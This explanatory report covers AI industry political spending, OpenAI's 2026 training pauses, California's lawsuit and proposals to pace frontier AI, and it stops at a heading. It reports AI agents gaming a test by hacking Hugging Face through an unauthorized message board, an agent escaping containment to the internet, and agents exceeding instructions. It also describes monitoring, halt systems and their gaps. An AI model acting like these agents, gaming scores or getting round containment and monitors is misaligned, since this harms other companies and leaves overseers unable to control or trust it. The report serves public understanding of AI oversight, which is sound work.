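Within two months of the Senate vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network began with about $100 million and wanted light regulation under a single national law. Its largest donors included Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

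In March 2026, Leading the Future backed three winners in Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, all in seats the party was almost certain to hold (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026).

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation". Bores thought the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice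 that a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

By October the network was struggling to raise money. Hashim and Irwin reported that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. The network had even spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

In November the network lost the only competitive general election it had entered. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that a group can build an impressive win rate this way, by giving money to candidates who would have won without it.

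Election figures that combine the crypto and AI industries need careful interpretation. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results by November 4. But the cryptocurrency industry supplied about $170 million of the $250 million that the two industries spent. AI groups spent about $79 million, including money from groups that favor regulation.

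The midterm results do not establish that voters punished the AI industry's candidates. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were AI "boosters" on its scale, but this would be evidence of such punishment only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans lost heavily everywhere, and so did most of those whom either AI network supported, including candidates backed by the side that wants more safeguards. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI did not decide most people's votes.

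The results may matter more to politicians than to voters. A super PAC gains influence when lawmakers fear that it will spend against them, and Hashim expects them to be less afraid of Leading the Future. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to affect a few primaries in 2028.

### Whether company messages change minds

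There is little direct evidence that the industry's messages make people more or less cautious. In a September 2026 poll reported in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 60 percent of American voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers", and the same share wanted to slow AI down even if China got ahead. The poll does not show that the executives' warnings changed voters' views, and most Americans already wanted slower development in 2023.

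In *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. Everyone used the same kind of chatbot, but those who expected it to care about them found it more trustworthy and effective. A company could therefore increase trust in its product by describing it as a caring companion, even if the product does not justify that trust.

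Advertising that a product uses AI can also put customers off. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024), in *Adverse Impacts of Revealing the Presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" Technology*, showed people product descriptions that differed only in whether they mentioned AI. Mentioning it made people less willing to buy, especially when a failure would have serious consequences, as with a medical device. Attitudes may have changed since, now that far more people use AI every day.

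These experiments measured immediate reactions to a few sentences. None tested a real advertising campaign, an executive's essay or a super PAC's advertisements, or followed people for months to see whether their views on regulation changed. A better study would randomly assign voters to see a company's warning, its reassurance or neither, and ask them weeks later which regulations they favored. Until someone does this, claims that the industry has frightened the public into supporting regulation, or reassured people into opposing it, are mostly guesses.

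### The defense that companies correct exaggerated fear

The industry's defenders argue that the public already hears too much about disaster and that companies only supply the other side. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* describes the fear of AI as a moral panic like those that greeted many other new technologies. The defense has some force, because public fear can do damage, as Germany's fear of nuclear reactors did. Companies also know more about their products than most of their critics do, and they are entitled to argue against laws they think harmful.

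Correcting a fear takes evidence, but the industry's reassurances have often relied on assertion. Andreessen's essay assured readers that AI would no more come alive than a toaster would, but AI can cause harm without being alive, as when agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Voters also learn nothing about AI when the industry funds a candidate in a safe seat.

Companies can better answer exaggerated fears by letting outsiders test their models and publish the results, including the unflattering ones. The UK institute's report on Mythos could calm some readers because it stated that the simulated network lacked defenses found in many real ones. That reassurance was credible because the report also confirmed that the model was more capable than its predecessors.

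## OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of the training of its best models without being ordered to. These pauses are the clearest cases so far of a leading AI company halting its own work. Both followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environments where the company trained or tested them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

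In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorized message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700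 took part in the hack.

The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face thought they wanted the answers. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. At least one agent recognized that another was doing something malicious and refused to take part. The motive is less sinister than sabotage but not very reassuring, because companies train models by rewarding high scores, and hundreds of agents treated another company's security as an obstacle to getting one.

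The direct harm was small. The intruders reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no other effect on the models and data its customers use. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". AI company employees then issued a statement, and company heads called for a slowdown.

### What stopped and what continued

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and early tests of a new model, Astra | An agent in training reached a public chatbot |
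| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models, until October 1 |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, and work that already met the new security rules | ChatGPT and outside developers' access to OpenAI's models |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Condition for resuming | Better containment and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence that the model was aligned | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break the containment |

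OpenAI announced the first pause on August 18, but it had begun stopping work in July. Immediately after the attack, it suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before resuming it, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Associated Press counts the July stop as the first of the two halts, so "two pauses" does not refer to the same events in every report.

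The other trigger was a forecast of danger. On August 7 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking ability, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI calls a model critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the July attack, but OpenAI was partly following its own existing rule. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during the development of any critical model, whether or not the company meant to release it.

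Under that framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The August statement does not identify who ordered the pause or give its start or end date. OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense when it told the public about them.

The September pause began with an agent that was practicing web searches on a stored copy of the internet. On September 20 it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours, a delay that Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) emphasized in its headline. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff who received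 a top-priority alert had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top priority, as an escape to the internet should have been, they missed the deadline by more than an hour.

OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the stop to its other most capable models. It explained that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI never restarted the run. It planned a new one with more alignment training, although the old run had already penalized this kind of escape, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

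Some early coverage connected the pause to different incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) noted that on the same day, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI's report gives the September 20 escape as the reason for the pause, which fits better with the repairs the company made.

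OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, or 11 days. But it wrote in its September 25 announcement that it had "subsequently decided" to extend the stop beyond the first run, so the full pause may have lasted as little as six days.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI set out its new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. During the September pause, it had described its plans for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough.

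| Change | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet in frontier training | Three layers of barriers separate models from the internet, and OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get through | A more capable model might still escape |
| Central halt system | Stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order | A person or a monitor has to give the order |
| Safety cases | Developers document why a training run is safe before continuing it | OpenAI does not yet know how to make them rigorous |
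| Staged reviews | A model must pass one review before employees use it in their real work and another before public release | OpenAI reviews its own models |

The halt system, called Control Room, works at the level of the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on researchers writing an off switch into each experiment. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop producing output. The 35-second limit would have made little difference in September, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order to halt. To address that delay, work now also stops automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

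Safety cases are the least finished of the four changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI is harder to analyze than aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. A safety case is useful only if somebody has tried hard to break its assumptions. Before the September escape, for example, OpenAI had a safety case, but one of its main assumptions was false, and a model discovered this before the company did.

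The ban on internet access also ends early, when a model passes its first review. Employees can then use it with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a large change in risk. At this stage the company relies more on alignment and monitoring than on isolating the model, though it also holds that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research. The strictest rules therefore apply during training, and a model that helps build its successor may work under looser ones.

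### How an outsider could know that a pause was real

ChatGPT worked normally throughout both pauses, so customers could not tell that anything had stopped. Electricity use would not have been conclusive either, because a company can switch its chips from training to serving customers. Almost everything the public knows about the pauses comes from OpenAI.

There are reasons to believe OpenAI's claim that work stopped. The company admitted embarrassing failures, including the slow response in September, and hundreds of employees would probably have known if training had secretly continued. A false account would also have given California's attorney general, who was already investigating, an obvious target. But these reasons provide little evidence of exactly which work stopped or for how long.

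Good access would not remove every doubt. After testing OpenAI's internal monitoring with deep access, METR reported in October that the system in use in July had gaps. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators of the Hugging Face attack examined were fake. An inspector who relied only on logs of agents' actions could therefore miss something.

Checking whether a training run is active is easier than working out what an agent was trying to do. Control Room tracks the models running across OpenAI's research computers, so an embedded evaluator could compare Control Room's records with chip usage and employees' reports. OpenAI would have to give the evaluator access before a pause, because an inspector who arrives afterward has to trust the company's records.

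METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents, including their causes in training and whether the company's remedies would work. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the investigators' August report objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for independence. The reader wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as American air-crash investigators. The investigators themselves wrote that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, they had only six days to study 1,200 agents, and they examined the attack rather than the pauses.

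### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no amount. The two pauses add up to 25 days at most. Other training continued during the August pause, so the loss of research time was probably less than that, except for the largest planned run, which OpenAI put on hold without saying when it would go ahead.

Monitoring may slow OpenAI's work more than the pauses did, because its effect lasts as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work being monitored. With a fixed stock of chips, a year of such work would take about 14.4 months. The estimate covers only the running of models, not every part of training, and the figure varies widely between tasks.

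The company also scrapped the release of a new model in late September (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). That may be the largest single commercial loss, although the company could use some of the work in later models.

The autumn's releases suggest that OpenAI did not fall far behind. It released Astra on September 3, about two weeks after announcing the first pause, and followed it with an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Google released models faster, with four in seven weeks, and its Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking in late October. But by November 18, the firm ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's newest model.

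The pauses probably delayed OpenAI's best models by one to four weeks and led it to cancel one product, but it stayed among the top three companies. Its rank is only a rough measure of the pauses' effect, since nobody knows how good its models would have been without them. Its rivals were not all working at full speed either. Anthropic had disclosed three escapes of its own during outside security tests, and 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training in some environments.

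### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco. The state argues that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about its safety practices. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

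The state's most serious new allegation is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The incidents may differ greatly in severity, and the state says OpenAI refused to give details of them all. The state also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

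OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may well be true, given Anthropic's escapes, but it supports regulating the whole industry more than it supports excusing OpenAI.

California relies on the law of public nuisance and on its law against unfair business practices, which the nonprofits led by Public Citizen had used four days earlier. The attorney general has an easier path than the nonprofits because he does not have to show that he lost money or property. The nonprofits want a halt to development, but the state wants OpenAI only to stop the practices the state considers unlawful and remove the danger to the public.

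The fines alone would hardly deter OpenAI. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 incidents would come to $400,000 if a court counted each one as a single violation. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled, and the state also wants any profits from the violations. A court order would matter more, because OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming work in August and September and could relax them at any time. A judge could make similar conditions binding and punish the company for ignoring them.

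The suit could also affect what companies disclose. A company that expects its incident reports to become evidence has a reason to write fewer of them. But California is suing partly over incidents that OpenAI didn't disclose, so withholding them is risky too. A law requiring companies to report every serious escape would remove much of the temptation to withhold reports.

### Three readings of the pauses

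People who favor short pauses can point out that OpenAI stopped, closed particular gaps and restarted within weeks, without losing its customers or its position. Monitoring probably improved as well: the July attack went unnoticed for nearly two weeks, while the September alarm came within 15 minutes. But September's case was much simpler, and the agent escaped even after a month of work on containment. There is also little evidence that OpenAI's models became less inclined to try to get past its safeguards.

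A more cynical reading is that companies stop only after an accident. The dates support it, since OpenAI began its first pause after agents had attacked another company and its second after an agent had reached the internet. The concern about Astra is a partial exception, because it arose from early tests, before anyone had reported harm from that model. But it came weeks after the July attack, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have paused for the test results alone. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". With no government ready to order a stop, the timing of the next pause also depends on OpenAI, which expects to "hit pause" again.

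This is dangerous if the next accident is much worse. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence).

The pauses were too brief to matter as a way of slowing AI. Lifland's group estimates that even a six-week delay to a pretraining run would hardly matter if other research continued. But the September pause was meant to close a gap in a network, and 11 days may have been enough for that. OpenAI did not claim to have solved alignment, which nobody could have done in that time.

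The hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run, which received much less attention, comes closer to what supporters of a longer pause want. OpenAI made lifting the hold depend on evidence about how the model behaves rather than on a date or a software repair. It did not publish how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met the condition or dropped it.

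## The companies' 2026 proposals to slow down together

OpenAI decided on its pauses alone, and its rivals could keep working during them. In the same months, people at several leading AI companies began asking for rules that would slow all of them at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step plan for doing this in September 2026 and outlined a law in November. By then, outside evaluators had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

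### From Anthropic's June argument to the employees' statement

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world needed agreed ways to slow AI development. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely being able to program to doing most of the coding at the leading AI companies. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In the essay's foreign policy, democracies ally and use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies, an approach in which The Decoder saw Cold War logic.

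Anthropic also published figures on its own use of AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Their research output did not necessarily rise as much, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

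In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

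Many of the signers were senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The 2023 letter had mostly asked other people to stop, but these signers would have to obey any limits that resulted from their request. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained in a personal comment that they needed the government because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

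### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage.

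Amodei proposed that each frontier company first admit embedded evaluators. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, examine how it trains its models and test the finished ones. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Amodei wrote, "We owe it to humanity to try" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*).

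The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the idea within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

Amodei modeled the evaluators on bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. But this access helps only if someone acts on what the evaluators find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

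### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff had started work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before the essay appeared. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

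The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's models had actually improved on well-defined tasks at nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

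When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

The unreleased models show that progress sped up beyond a single jump with Mythos. Outsiders could easily have missed this because, with only the released models, one could argue that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect what the evaluators hoped to find.

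OpenAI's data also suggest an acceleration. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The new trend covers less than a year and few models, so its exact slope is uncertain. But because the data come from a different company and use a different measure, the acceleration is less likely to be a quirk of Anthropic's benchmarks.

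METR did not find that AI can improve itself without people. AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life" to METR.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in a fuller, private report the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version would have assumed that the speedup was well below two.

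In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in her own post, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

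On November 10, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy applies whichever basis Anthropic used, but this wording let the company accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that it had been wrong in August.

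### Five principles for a law

On November 30 Amodei published the second part of his essay, in which he outlined a federal law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
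| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company |
| Speed limit | A wait before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

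The September plan had relied on companies to volunteer and then agree with one another. Under this outline, a government could stop a company that refused. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), a severe critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agreed with Amodei on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

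### The speed limit on recursive self-improvement

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies use models to filter data or speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding the work. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should attempt it. A law would need to draw a line somewhere between the two ends.

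He proposes drawing it with a waiting period. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. If a company finished such a model on March 1, a 60-day wait would keep its researchers on the previous model until April 30 while evaluators tested the new one. If the tests went badly, the agency could extend the wait before the new model had influenced its successor.

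This rule has an advantage over a ban on AI-assisted research, because nobody has to decide how much help from AI is too much. But it requires a definition of "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release ten small improvements, none of which counts as significant, and never have to wait. It could also train a smaller model on the new one's answers and use that instead. A careful law would add up small improvements and treat such copies as the same model.

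Anthropic adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that this is far less than Amodei recommends for everyone, and interpreted the gap as a sign of pressure from investors. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait over time. Two weeks is enough to run tests and to prevent a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one. The wait would delay the company little if it would have spent the two weeks on testing anyway.

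### How to measure the pace

Amodei's fifth principle needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss. For each piece of text, a model gives a probability p to the piece that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gives the right continuation a probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.876 means about 42 percent. Such small differences matter, since the drop from 0.904 to 0.876 would have taken OpenAI about 15 months at its old rate of improvement and would take a little over two months at its new rate.

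A limit on loss would catch progress that a limit on compute misses, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss without adding any operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from a METR employee making this point.

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve along with three objections. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. His examples, as reported by oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), include four OpenAI models scored on Anthropic's capability index:

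| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss was also a poor guide to capability for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

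Kaplan also warns that companies could change the number by choosing different training data or a different test format. A limit might also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time before the limit rises to find better ways of training.

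Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems himself, including how hard it is to compare companies. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply two companies' loss curves fall but not their levels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on loss would be good but weaker than other proposals. As an example of how companies could game it, they describe an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

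Other measures track what goes into research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. Because companies would have a reason to relabel that work as safety research, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape the limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their computing power, how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Yet midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between capabilities and safety, and without an outside check, readers have to trust the company's published split.

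Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Kaplan also wants to share data with OpenAI and others. A combination is harder to game than any single measure, but it gives companies more to argue about when one measure passes its limit and the others do not.

### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

A simple game shows why promises alone may fail. Two companies each choose to slow down or to race. The numbers measure how well one company does, given its own choice and its rival's.

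| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

A company gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down if its rival slows down, and 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down if its rival races. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down.

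Suppose inspectors catch a racing company with probability q and impose a penalty worth 2. Racing then brings 4 − 2q on average against a slow rival, where slowing brings 3, and 1 − 2q against a racing rival, where slowing brings 0. In both cases, slowing is the better choice only if inspectors catch more than half of violations. A penalty of 4 would lower that threshold to a quarter. With a penalty below 1, racing would remain the better choice even if inspectors caught every violation.

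Inspectors can also wrongly penalize a company that has slowed down. If they do so with probability f, and catch real violations with probability q, a company does better by slowing down only when q − f is more than one half. If they wrongly penalized a fifth of the companies that slowed down, they would have to catch more than 70 percent of real violations.

The companies also face this choice repeatedly. If both race forever after one of them cheats, the cheating company gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation can survive without inspectors as long as companies notice cheating and each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. But future losses won't deter a company that expects one breakthrough to end the contest, and recursive self-improvement makes that expectation more plausible.

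The payoffs may be wrong. The value of racing alone might fall from 4 to 2 if executives come to believe that it would probably end in disaster. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as the other did, and would need only enough evidence that the other was doing so. Amodei's warnings suggest that he sees the situation partly this way. If so, evaluators could be useful even without a large penalty.

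### What embedded evaluators could catch

Evaluators would probably be good at enforcing a waiting period. A model that works on its successor leaves records of which computers ran it and for what, and an evaluator with an employee's access could check them. Evaluators would be much worse at enforcing a limit on the overall pace. If a rule allowed 1.5 times the old rate of progress, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times would be too wide to show whether Anthropic had broken it.

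Catching a violation also matters less if nobody outside hears of it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report without METR's consent, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is a sensible concern in an effort to slow AI down. But Anthropic could also use its right to remove information to hide an embarrassing failure. Evaluators could address this by giving the full evidence to a government agency and publishing only the conclusions. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

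It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. A law that guaranteed access would remove that pressure. Anthropic plans to use evaluators from several organizations, which would make it harder to influence all of them.

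### Antitrust law

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for 90 days, customers would get worse products in the meantime, and the agreement would look much like a cartel's limit on output.

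Good intentions might not make an agreement to slow down together legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected a defense that treated competition itself as the danger. An AI company that told a judge racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

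Each company can still decide alone how fast to work, and Pachocki's proposal has companies adopt the common limits individually. Acting individually lowers the antitrust risk but does not remove it, because a court may infer an agreement when companies signal their plans publicly and then act alike. Congress could grant an exemption, as it did for farmers' cooperatives in 1922. A waiting period set by law would be simpler, because companies would not have to agree with one another to obey it. It would also carry a penalty, which voluntary promises lack.

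### The argument about China

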